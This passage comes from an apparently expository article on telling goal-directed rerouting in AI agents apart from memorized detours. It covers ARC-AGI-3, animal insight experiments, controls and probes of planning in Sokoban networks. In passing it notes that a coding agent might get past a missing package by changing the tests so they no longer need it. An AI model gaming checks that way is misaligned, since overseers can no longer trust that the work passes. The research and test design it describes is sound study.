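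Aryan and colleagues expect an adaptive agent to learn about the tile over several episodes and eventually choose between the two methods. By then, the tile may have become a memorized detour. They also suggest a design better suited to a blocked-path test, in which the agent masters the unchanged task before it encounters the changes. In that design, the tile is structurally new only on the first encounter.

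### Material newer than the model

For closed models, experimenters can use a package, game or problem created after the last stage of training, though this ensures only instance novelty. They should check that no earlier version was public, and block web access during the test.

The protection also weakens over time, because later models may train on the material once it is public, and even a hidden test can lose its value through repeated use. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that competitions using François Chollet's first set of ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, allowed about 10,000 evaluations over four years. The puzzles' creators took this as a sign that solvers had become overfitted to the hidden test. Competitors can overfit without seeing the puzzles, because each score helps them decide which version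 of their program to keep.

Developers can also train on large numbers of similar tasks. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes how a model can generate puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, which can produce millions of examples. The foundation believes leading models' training covered the first two ARC sets in this or a similar way, whether or not the developers intended it. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called the number 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

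### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation responded with a set of 135 small games, 110 of which it keeps private. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but it is not told the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the two sets share few mechanics.

The developers considered two games too similar if they found a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. This test is lenient because it catches only near-duplicates. If each separate solution takes 200 lines, the joint program must take no more than 200 for the games to count as too similar. The test also compares the games with one another, not with what a model was trained on.

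When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves.

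These scores depend heavily on what the model can carry over from one move to the next. The standard harness lets it keep notes, while the provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in *ARC Prize 2026*, by Faisal (2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
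| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the standard harness, Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead, with 81.2%.

The percentages are not success rates. For each completed level, an agent gets

score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient human on a first attempt. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets only 25%. A total of 70.3% could mean that the agent failed some levels, or that it completed every level with about 19% more actions than the human baseline.

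The best models can therefore work out unfamiliar rules quickly, and an invented mechanic alone will no longer stop them. It is less clear how much of this ability comes from practice on similar games. Scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in under six months. The models improved greatly in general during that time, but developers could also study the public games and generate others like them. The models are unlikely to have recalled particular solutions to the private games, but they may have been trained on the same kind of puzzle.

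ARC-AGI-3 is also not a blocked-path test. The agent has no usual route to block, and it has to infer the goal, so it may fail because it misunderstands what counts as winning. An experimenter could adapt the format by letting the agent win several levels with one method and then disabling that method on the next level.

### Closing the stock alternative

In Tolman and Honzik's maze, a block at point B closed both the usual path and the practised detour. An experimenter can strengthen any of the methods above in the same way, by listing the alternatives the agent is likely to have learned, closing all of them, and leaving open only a route the agent has to construct. In a maze, a search program can confirm that the goal is still reachable and that every remaining solution includes the new step.

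Outside a maze, an experimenter can easily overlook an alternative way to reach the goal. A coding agent that can't install a package may copy its files from another folder, write a replacement for it, or change the tests so that they no longer need it. A trial run with several different agents will probably reveal some of these alternatives.

Closing the alternatives also makes it easier to succeed by elimination, because an agent that tries everything will eventually find the one thing that works. ARC-AGI-3 addressed this by requiring that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although it allowed easier introductory levels. But random play is a weak baseline. The winner of an early competition on the games, a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried those first, scored 12.58% on hidden games. Running a similar program on a new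 obstacle would show how far an agent could get by trial and error.

### What makes the test fair

A new obstacle can defeat an agent for reasons unrelated to how it finds detours, so the tester first has to confirm that the task is still solvable. A search program can do this for a maze, and a person can do it for other tasks. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them independently completed every level on their first encounter.

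The agent must also be able to discover the change and remember it. If a working key looks the same as a useless one, the agent needs enough time to fail once and try something else. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much memory can matter. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software retained its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

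On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. A test harness should therefore help the agent remember what it finds out, but not give it strategies for getting past the obstacle.

The new obstacle should be about as difficult as a familiar one the agent already gets around. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on 2% of its steps. It will complete a familiar detour of 12 steps in 78% of attempts but a new one of 40 steps in only 45%, even if it is equally good at finding both. Matching the number of steps removes this difference. Where an exact match is impossible, the experimenter can use a range of difficulties, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) did with unfamiliar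 gridworlds.

Finally, the goal has to stay the same, with the same reward or instruction, and the new route must be allowed. If the only way to complete a coding task is to bypass a security setting, an agent that stops and asks for permission has not failed the test.

### A design for a maze agent

The ball in the corridor can be the basis of a complete test. The test needs some care to design, because an agent that picks up every ball it sees would clear the corridor by habit.

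1. **Train two tasks.** Generate a million mazes of 11 by 11 squares that the agent can see in full. When a lamp at the edge is green, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal square and loses 0.05 for picking up a ball. When the lamp is blue, it earns 1 for carrying a ball to a marked square.
2. **Include a familiar detour.** In a third of the green mazes, put a door that never opens on the shortest route and leave a corridor open round it.
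3. **Keep the new pattern out.** Place balls and marked squares only in dead-end squares, which have a single open neighbour, and let the agent put balls down only on marked squares. No route between two other squares passes through a dead end, so a ball can never block one.
4. **Draw the test mazes.** Freeze the weights and generate 200 mazes from new seeds, all with a green lamp. Close both the shortest route and the familiar way round it with doors. Leave two other corridors, each with a ball in it, and let only one of them lead to the goal. Choose at random which ball is nearer to the agent. In half of the mazes, let the useless corridor head more directly towards the goal than the useful one.
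5. **Check the mazes.** Use a search program to confirm that the agent can reach the goal only by picking up the ball in the useful corridor. Keep only mazes in which this takes as many actions as a familiar detour from step 2.

An agent that follows its habits under a green lamp will leave the balls alone and never reach the goal. An agent that picks up the nearest ball, or one that simply heads toward the goal, will start with the wrong corridor in about half of the mazes. An agent that chooses a ball because of where its corridor leads should start with the right corridor almost every time.

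If the agent ignores both balls, it may not have recognized them outside a dead end. The experimenter can check this by switching the lamp to blue in mazes with balls in the corridors. If the agent fetches those balls, it can recognize and lift them, so its failure under the green lamp has another cause.

### A design for a coding agent

The coding agent is told to run a project's tests, which require a package that is not yet installed. The computer has an invented installer with 20 packages, each with a different mark. The installer stores the mark of the last package removed and accepts a new package only if the stored mark is the right one. Ordinary installers often require one package to be present before another can be installed, but removing a package does not normally allow the next to be installed.

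Suppose the installer initially remembers the mark "rikt", and the relevant packages are these:

| Package | Its own mark | Mark the installer must remember |
|---|---|---|
| The one the tests need | dov | lum |
| First helper | sef | rikt |
| Second helper | lum | sef |

The agent needs five commands: it has to install and remove the first helper, do the same with the second, and then install the package it needs. A short manual explains the rule, and a listing shows both marks for every package, so the agent can work backwards from "dov" without guessing.

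The experimenter freezes or selects the model first, then draws the marks and the order of the packages at random. This draw adds little protection by itself because the solution depends only on which two of the other 19 packages are the helpers. That leaves 19 × 18 = 342 possibilities, even though 20 packages can be ordered in far more ways. The novelty comes mainly from the rule, which the experimenter should keep off the internet. An outside company that runs the model may also store the test, so a later model from that company should get a different rule.

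The usual workarounds have to fail as well. The computer has only one version of each package, no source code for the packages, and no network connection. In a clean environment the installer starts from "rikt" again, so the original error returns. The installer runs under a separate account that the agent can't modify, and the experimenter runs the final tests on an untouched copy of the test files.

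An agent could still find the helpers by trying every package, so the instructions state that the installer will lock after four failures beyond the first. A program that guesses at random, never repeats a failed choice, and wastes no attempts on the package it needs finds both helpers before the installer locks in 10 of 342 cases, or about 3%.

For comparison, the same agent gets an ordinary installer, where the required package depends on a chain of four others. This task also takes five commands, and its manual and listing are the same length. If the agent handles the ordinary chain but not the invented one, the number of steps is unlikely to explain the failure.

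The rule may be new for an installer, but a language model's training text describes many puzzles in which one move makes the next possible, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The model may well use what it learned from them. It still has to work out from the marks in the listing which packages to install and remove on this computer, because none of those puzzles specifies that.

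## Controls and the strength of the evidence

The clearest evidence of how separately learned skills can produce a new solution comes from pigeons, because the experimenters had taught the birds every relevant skill. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) adapted a test that Köhler had given to chimpanzees. Köhler hung a banana out of reach and left a wooden crate about 2.5 metres away. The chimpanzees jumped for the banana and failed to reach it. One of them then paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate closer, jumped from it and pulled down the fruit. Little is known about these chimpanzees' earlier experience with crates. Pigeons normally don't push objects towards a target or climb on things to reach others, so the researchers could decide which birds learned which skill.

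### Pigeons with different training

The four birds with the fullest training learned separately to push a cardboard box towards a green spot, which was moved to random places along the wall, and to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana overhead. The banana was never there while they learned to push. Pushing when there was no green spot went unrewarded, and the birds eventually stopped. They also learned not to jump or fly at the banana. Seven other birds received variations of this training. In most of the tests, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood somewhere else, and there was no green spot.

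| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards the spot, climbing and pecking, not jumping | 4 | Three solved the problem within about two minutes; the fourth took 24 minutes, the first 20 under strong film lights |
| The same, but with jumping and flying left alone | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, with aimless pushing | 2 | Pushed the box around aimlessly; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
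| Climbing and pecking, no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, no climbing | 2 | Failed even with the banana directly above the box |

The three fastest birds first looked back and forth between the banana and the box. Then they pushed the box towards the banana, corrected its course on the way, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Nobody had rewarded them for pushing a box towards a banana before, so this was not a memorized detour.

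The birds' behavior was not necessarily goal-directed rerouting either. Epstein and colleagues suggest that one habit set up the next. Pushing brought the box under the banana, a sight that had always preceded climbing, so a bird could complete the sequence without foreseeing its end. It is less clear why the birds pushed the box towards the banana in the first place. Birds that had learned to push the box towards the spot but not to peck the banana did not push the box towards the banana until they had learned to peck it.

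In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) later put the box behind a door that the bird had learned to open. The one pigeon he tested reached the banana in just under four minutes. It kept pecking at the open door, and it pushed the box back and forth near the banana for over 50 seconds before climbing. This looks more like several habits competing than like a plan. An AI agent could also combine old habits into a new sequence, so success on a structurally novel obstacle is stronger evidence against a memorized detour than for goal-directed rerouting.

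### Two boxes with the same training

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, looked for a choice that would show whether pigeons understood what the box was for or had only linked habits together. They first repeated the original test with two birds. One pushed the box around for 20 minutes, often close to the banana, without climbing onto it. They then realized they had left out a step of the original training, in which pushing without a target went unrewarded. After they added this step and a short delay before each reward, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, so its earlier failure had come from a detail of its training.

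For the main experiment, Cook and Fowler built two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and upright metal points on top, so a pigeon could not stand on it. The birds received equal training in pushing both boxes to a target, but they practised climbing on boxes of other colours. A bird that wanted something to stand on should have moved only the flat box, whereas a bird pushing out of habit had no reason to prefer either.

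One bird pushed both boxes around in two tests of about ten minutes and never reached the banana. The other reached it in all three of its tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds. Success rate alone would not show that in the second test this bird moved the useless box 302 cm and the useful one 183 cm. With the flat box alone, it took 24 seconds.

The researchers also checked that this bird could tell the boxes apart. When only the spiked box earned a reward, the bird quickly learned to push only that one. This does not establish that it knew the spikes would stop it from standing on the box. A bird pursuing the banana without this knowledge might also have moved both boxes. Cook and Fowler add that seeing two rewarded boxes at once may have been distracting. With only two birds (a third hardly touched the boxes), the experiment is suggestive at best, but its design is useful for testing AI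 agents.

### Varying and equalizing an AI agent's training

Both controls are easier to apply to AI agents because experimenters can copy an agent exactly. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend giving identical copies different histories and comparing them. They warn that an untrained copy is a poor control for identifying which part of the training mattered. The control copy should go through the same history except for the feature in question.

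To test whether the maze agent needs practice with a detour, the experimenter trains two copies on mazes with the same number of closed doors and side corridors. In the first copy's mazes, a closed door often blocks the shortest route and a side corridor leads around it. In the second copy's mazes, the closed doors are placed where they block nothing. The experimenter then tests both copies with a closed door on the shortest route. If the first copy succeeds in 95% of mazes and the second in 20%, practice with this detour accounts for the difference of 75 percentage points. If both succeed in 95%, neither needed the practice.

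Practice with closed doors may have taught the first copy to look for open routes in general, so even a large difference between the copies does not prove that it memorized the detour. The experimenter can check this by giving both copies an obstacle that neither has met. The first copy should still do better if it learned to reroute in general, but not if it learned a habit tied to closed doors.

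The comparison resembles a standard measure of memorization, which *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) gives for image classifiers as

mem = P(correct | trained with the example) − P(correct | trained without it)

The probabilities are averages over repeated training runs, since training is partly random. To limit the retraining, the researchers removed only the hardest 5% of examples. For a detour, the equivalent of a single example is every episode that contains it. With a large language model, it is usually practical to vary only the fine-tuning, so both copies still share any detours in the pretraining data.

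An experimenter could instead equalize a coding agent's history by fine-tuning it on 500 recoveries that use a clean environment and 500 that install another version of the package. The two sets should match in kinds of error, length and reward. In each test, a new error message describes a conflict that only one of the two fixes can resolve. Each fix is the right one in half of the tests, so an agent that always prefers the same fix, or picks at random, will be right about half the time. An agent picking at random would get 15 or more out of 20 tests right only about 2% of the time.

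As in Tolman and Honzik's maze, the experimenter should give most weight to the agent's first choice. The message must not contain a phrase that training paired with one of the fixes. A separate test should confirm that the agent knows what each fix does, which Cook and Fowler could not confirm for their birds.

An experimenter comparing novel obstacles with familiar ones can match the layouts as well as the number of steps. Arghal and colleagues made matched versions of their grids by reflecting them, rotating them, transposing them, or swapping the start and the goal. Each change preserves the grid's size, its wall density and the length of the best path. The model they tested did about equally well on the original and changed grids, which suggests that it did not depend on particular layouts. These changes provide only instance novelty, because a rotated maze still contains the same kinds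 of obstacle. But they can produce many versions of both the familiar and the novel test, which makes an unusual layout less likely to distort the comparison.

### Sham obstacles

A sham obstacle looks like a real one but leaves the usual route open. An agent that has learned to take a detour whenever it sees the obstacle will take it anyway. In the maze, the experimenter could put a closed door on the route and leave a visible gap in the wall beside it. An agent heading for the goal should walk through the gap, while one with a habit of turning away from closed doors should take the long corridor.

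Animal researchers have used similar controls. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience* describes a transparent tube that dogs tilted to make a reward roll out. One side had a working trap and the other had a trap that looked the same but caught nothing, so dogs could not solve the task by avoiding anything that looked like a trap. In *Comparing the Performances of Apes*, some chimpanzees spat water into a tube to float a peanut within reach, and the successful ones spat mostly when the water could move the peanut.

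For a coding agent, the sham could be an old log that reports a failed installation of a package that is now installed. If the agent reinstalls the package before running the tests, it may be responding to the error message out of habit, or it may be acting out of caution. To make caution a less likely explanation, the instructions should state that the package works, and reinstalling it should take noticeable time.

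Some tests of language models apply the same idea to famous puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses puzzles with small edits that make the solution trivial. In one, a person opens all of 100 lockers, a second person closes every other one, and nothing further happens. The famous solution is no longer needed, but models may still apply it. The puzzle writers were told to check that large models got the edited puzzle wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. The failures therefore show that familiar solutions can mislead models, but they overstate how often this happens.

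*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model that answered without extended reasoning correctly concluded that their number stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and went back to the familiar growth pattern. A long written deliberation is therefore not good evidence that an agent has worked out its response afresh. (Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.)

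### Moving or removing the goal

If an agent takes a detour to reach a goal, it should stop doing so when the goal is no longer there. Psychologists use this idea in tests of outcome devaluation. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, an animal might learn to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have its fill of one reward and tests whether it still works for that reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes of access either to the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or to another flavour. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour. The lever gave no reward during the test, so the mice could not relearn its value there.

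With an AI agent, moving the goal is usually more informative than removing it, because the experimenter can predict where an agent pursuing the goal should go. Suppose the experimenter moves the goal square into the room, in plain view in front of the closed door. An agent that still runs down the side corridor is not doing so to reach the goal square. It may be heading for something else, as in the cases of goal misgeneralization, so the experimenter should also vary what lies at the end of the corridor. For a coding agent, the experimenter could change the instruction from running the tests to listing the project's files, which does not require the missing package.

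The agent has to register the change. Schulz and Scheuber propose either telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless or silently setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, and then testing the agent without feedback. The silent method works only if the agent can learn during that phase. If its weights are frozen and it never observes the reward, even a planner would continue as before. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar mistake in human research, where incomplete devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. The experimenter can check for this by moving the goal with every route open. If the agent goes straight to the new position, it has registered the move, and the experimenter can then add the obstacle.

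An agent can pass this test without planning, because an agent that uses a successor representation can also adapt when the reward moves. A test that closes a door and moves the goal at the same time is harder to pass without search.

### How much a success or failure counts

Controls help to show what goal-directed rerouting and memorized detours each predict, and a likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over the other. The ratio is the probability of the result if the agent reroutes towards the goal, divided by its probability if the agent relies on memorized detours. A ratio above 1 favours rerouting, and one below 1 favours memory. Suppose an agent gets round a familiar block with probability 0.95 under both explanations, and round a novel block with probability 0.60 if it reroutes and 0.05 if it relies on memory. Success at the familiar block then has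 a ratio of 1, which favours neither explanation, while success at the novel block has a ratio of 12, which favours rerouting.

| Result | Probability under rerouting | Probability under memory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a familiar block | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Success on a novel block | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Failure on a novel block | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Success on familiar blocks has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change an observer's opinion, however many the agent gets round. An observer who initially considers memorized detours and rerouting equally likely should put the probability of rerouting at 92% after one success on a novel block and at 30% after one failure. An observer who starts at 10% should move to 57% after a success or 4% after a failure. The failure is weaker evidence than the success because an agent that reroutes would also fail 40%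 of the time.

These probabilities are assumptions, but an experimenter can estimate them. To estimate the figure for familiar blocks, the experimenter can run the agent on new instances of obstacles it practised. To estimate the 0.05, the experimenter can run agents that have only habits, such as short scripts or a lookup table of trained responses. If they succeed in 5 of 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 11.3%, which puts the ratio for a novel success between about 5 and 37. The 0.60 is harder to estimate because it depends on how well the agent can carry out each step of the detour.

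Doubt about whether the block was new to the agent can matter even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training contained the block, and that the agent would then succeed with probability 0.95 under either explanation. The probability of success is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.635 under rerouting and 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14 under memory, so the ratio of the two falls from 12 to 4.5. At a 50% chance, it is only about 1.6. A single impressive detour may therefore be weak evidence when the model is closed and outsiders cannot search its training data.

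An experimenter can multiply the ratios from several blocks if the results are independent. Repeating the same maze with a frozen agent adds little, because the agent will probably do the same thing again. With 20 different novel blocks, six successes and 14 failures give a combined ratio of about 16 in favour of rerouting. But six is far from the expected number of successes under either explanation, which is about 12 for rerouting and about one for memory. Exactly six would occur in roughly 0.5% of such tests under rerouting and 0.03% under memory. This result suggests that neither explanation is right as it stands. The agent may reroute round some kinds of obstacle and not others, or it may combine old habits as the pigeons seem to have done.

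### When an agent fails because it lacks the ability

An agent can pursue a goal and still fail because it cannot do what the detour requires. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

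In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks' heights as often as it liked, but each measurement was imprecise. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could measure a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. The score was the model's actual improvement over random pairs, divided by the improvement in the simulation. For example, if towers averaged 15 cm with random pairs, 17 cm in the simulation and 16.5 cm when the model built them, the score would be 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

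Everitt and colleagues tested models in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. In another test, a tower collapsed during construction, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher scores were also more inclined to rebuild.

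An experimenter can apply the same method to the ball that blocks a corridor. Suppose the agent recognizes the ball in 90% of cases, lifts it in 95% of attempts and completes the remaining route in 70%. If these rates are independent, an agent that fully used its abilities would succeed in about 60% of mazes (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70). The 0.60 in the likelihood example could come from such a calculation. If the agent succeeds in only 15% of mazes, and random moves never succeed, its score is 0.25. But if it could lift the ball in only 24% of attempts, full use of its abilities would produce a success rate of about 15%, and its score would be 1.

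A failure is stronger evidence against rerouting when the agent is better at each step. If the product were 0.90, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, compared with 0.42 before.

This method has a serious limitation for detours because it assumes that the agent understands how the steps fit together. Everitt and colleagues had to nudge the models in three of their four main tasks to make them realize that their first idea might not be the best one. In a blocked-path test, the agent has to work out how the steps fit together to find the detour, so a hint would give the answer away. Without the hint, a low score may mean that the agent relied on habit, could not find the right combination of steps, or did not try hard enough. The experimenter can give the hint afterwards, in a separate run. If the agent then succeeds, it had the skills but had not found the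 combination by itself.

Wrong beliefs are another source of failure. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the activity of the language model they tested. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal in the reconstructed grid. The model may often have been moving sensibly toward a goal it had located in the wrong place. Some of this agreement must be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good. Changing the activity in a single layer also did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear how much the model relied on the information the small network extracted.

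### Scores based on small changes

Some researchers infer memorization from how much a model's performance drops when they change a problem slightly. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is who from their statements. The researchers fine-tuned models on such puzzles and then changed one statement, or part of one, so that the puzzle had a different answer but was about equally hard. Their score is

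memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles also solved after the change) / all puzzles

A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 45 of them after the change gets a score of 0.45. On training puzzles with eight people, scores reached about 0.5.

The same training also improved the models' reasoning. After training on only the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. In another model, Llama3-8B, the memorization score rose during training, even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. Suppose a model first solves 30 of 100 puzzles and fails 24 of those after the change, then later solves 90 and fails 45. Its score rises from 0.24 to 0.45, while the share it fails drops from 80% to 50%. The score therefore measures how many puzzles the model may have memorized, and it can be high even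 as the model's reasoning improves.

The main objection is that such drops also reflect difficulty. Suppose a solver with no memory gets any puzzle right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. When the puzzles it solved are changed, it fails 30% of them by chance, so its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the changed puzzles are harder and it solves only half of them, its score rises to 0.35. Xie and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty similar and also compared training puzzles with new ones. The fine-tuned models generally had higher scores on the training puzzles, which is better evidence of memorization than any single score. Scores were also higher for puzzles with more people. Xie and colleagues suggest that models, like people, may memorize what they do not understand, but less reliable solving could explain part of this.

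Not every test tries to keep difficulty constant. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes changes that leave the solution method intact from changes that require harder skills, and its hard set consists of the second kind. A drop in performance on that set could come from memorization, the extra difficulty, or both. Retraining without an example does not fully separate these causes. *APEX* (2026) points out that unusual or hard examples also tend to get high memorization scores from that method.

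Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, applied a similar test to eight models that write code. They made increasingly strong changes to each problem and recorded the largest drop in performance from one level to the next. They concede that a large drop can mean either memorization or a gap in the model's knowledge. A small drop is also ambiguous, because they made only changes that a person would ignore and that leave the correct answer the same. A model that still recognizes a well-known bug can recite the published fix. Small drops on Defects4J, a widely used collection of bugs, are therefore weaker evidence of real skill than the researchers suggest.

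A test of detours should change the correct response. The experimenter could take 100 mazes from training and 100 new ones with the same kind of closed door, and move the opening in each so that the detour is on the other side but equally long. If this change makes the agent fail in many more of the training mazes than the new ones, it probably memorized some of the training detours. If the agent fails equally often in both, the cause is more likely to be difficulty or a general habit of turning to one side.

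The result may differ from one maze to the next. Xie and colleagues divided the puzzles their models had solved into those the models still solved after the puzzle was changed and those they no longer solved, then tried to predict each puzzle's group from the activity inside Llama3-8B. Given one puzzle from each group, their best predictor correctly identified which was which about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model may well have recalled the answers to some puzzles and reasoned its way through others.

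## Networks that learn to plan, and whether a learned detour can serve a goal

One objection to the contrast between memorized detours and goal-directed rerouting is that all of a trained network's weights come from training, so whatever it does at an obstacle is a learned response. Even a model that reasons through a new puzzle uses abilities it acquired in training, so on this view a planner has merely memorized how to plan.

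The objection rests on a confusion between how an agent learned an alternative and what makes it choose that alternative now. Suppose the maze agent took the side corridor thousands of times in training. If it takes the corridor today because closed doors trigger a left turn, it is following a memorized detour, but if it does so because the corridor is open and leads to the goal, it is rerouting, even though it learned the corridor in training. The table gives examples of each combination.

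| | A cue triggers the alternative | The agent selects it for where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| **Practised in training** | The maze agent turns left at every closed door | Cully and colleagues' damaged robot adopts a stored gait after measuring that it works |
| **New combination** | The pigeons may have linked separate habits into a new sequence | A puzzle-solving network plans a route round a wall that has just appeared |

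Training can also produce the selection process itself. Someone can memorize the procedure for long multiplication without memorizing the product of 4,817 and 326. Similarly, a learned planning procedure gives different answers for different mazes, while a memorized left turn stays the same even when the far end of the corridor is blocked. This answers the objection in principle, but it matters only if training produces planners rather than larger collections of habits. The strongest evidence that training can produce planners comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

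### Reading a plan from a network's activity

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. DRC, a network design from 2019, plays the game well without a search program or a built-in model of the game's rules. It learns from rewards alone: 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step. It has a memory, and its three layers process the board three times before each move. Extra processing time before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, which was possible evidence of planning but could have had other causes.

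Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them. To read the plans, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square of the board, a probe used 32 numbers from the corresponding position in the network to predict whether a box would later leave that square and, if so, in which direction. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), the probe had only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. It did far better than a probe that received the board directly.

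The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over rounds of processing, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several could grow at once. The network formed routes even after the researchers had removed the agent from the board.

One set of hand-made levels tested whether this growth mattered. In each, the obvious first push closes off a corridor that the agent still needs. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three extra steps of waiting when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the plan has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can change the first move. A stored response to the opening position would not need more time for a longer corridor.

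In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used similar probes on a standard set of hard levels to predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. When they made it wait six steps before acting, about 75% of these early circles disappeared, so the circles had evidently served mainly to give the network time to compute.

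### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They then edited the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route read as a move in that direction. The table shows how often the agent solved the level the long way after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

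| Edited layer | Long path for the agent | Random edit | Long route for the box | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets, so the evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer. In the third layer, the difference is large for both kinds of route.

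These results show that the agent uses the plan, but not how the plan arises. A network that merely picked one of several memorized routes would also change course if someone edited its pick. A more telling result is that when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on their agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. By then the agent was in a position it would not have chosen, as the taxi models were after a forced turn.

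### What happens when a route fails

Bush and colleagues also added a wall across the planned route after the first step. In all five examples they show, the plan moved to another route within the next few steps. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. In the other two, the agent kept to the longer route, much as Thorndike's chickens ignored a shortcut. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network sometimes stops searching for a better route once it has found a connected one. They give no success rates for either test, and they designed the levels to make the plans easy to see.

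The most detailed account of how a plan changes comes from Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the network stores its plan in channels, each of which is a grid with one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops as follows:

1. High values appear next to the boxes and the targets.
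2. Learned weights extend each path one square at a time, usually straight ahead and sometimes round a corner.
3. Walls produce negative values, which stop the path.
4. The same weights carry the negative values back along the path and weaken it, so that another path can grow.
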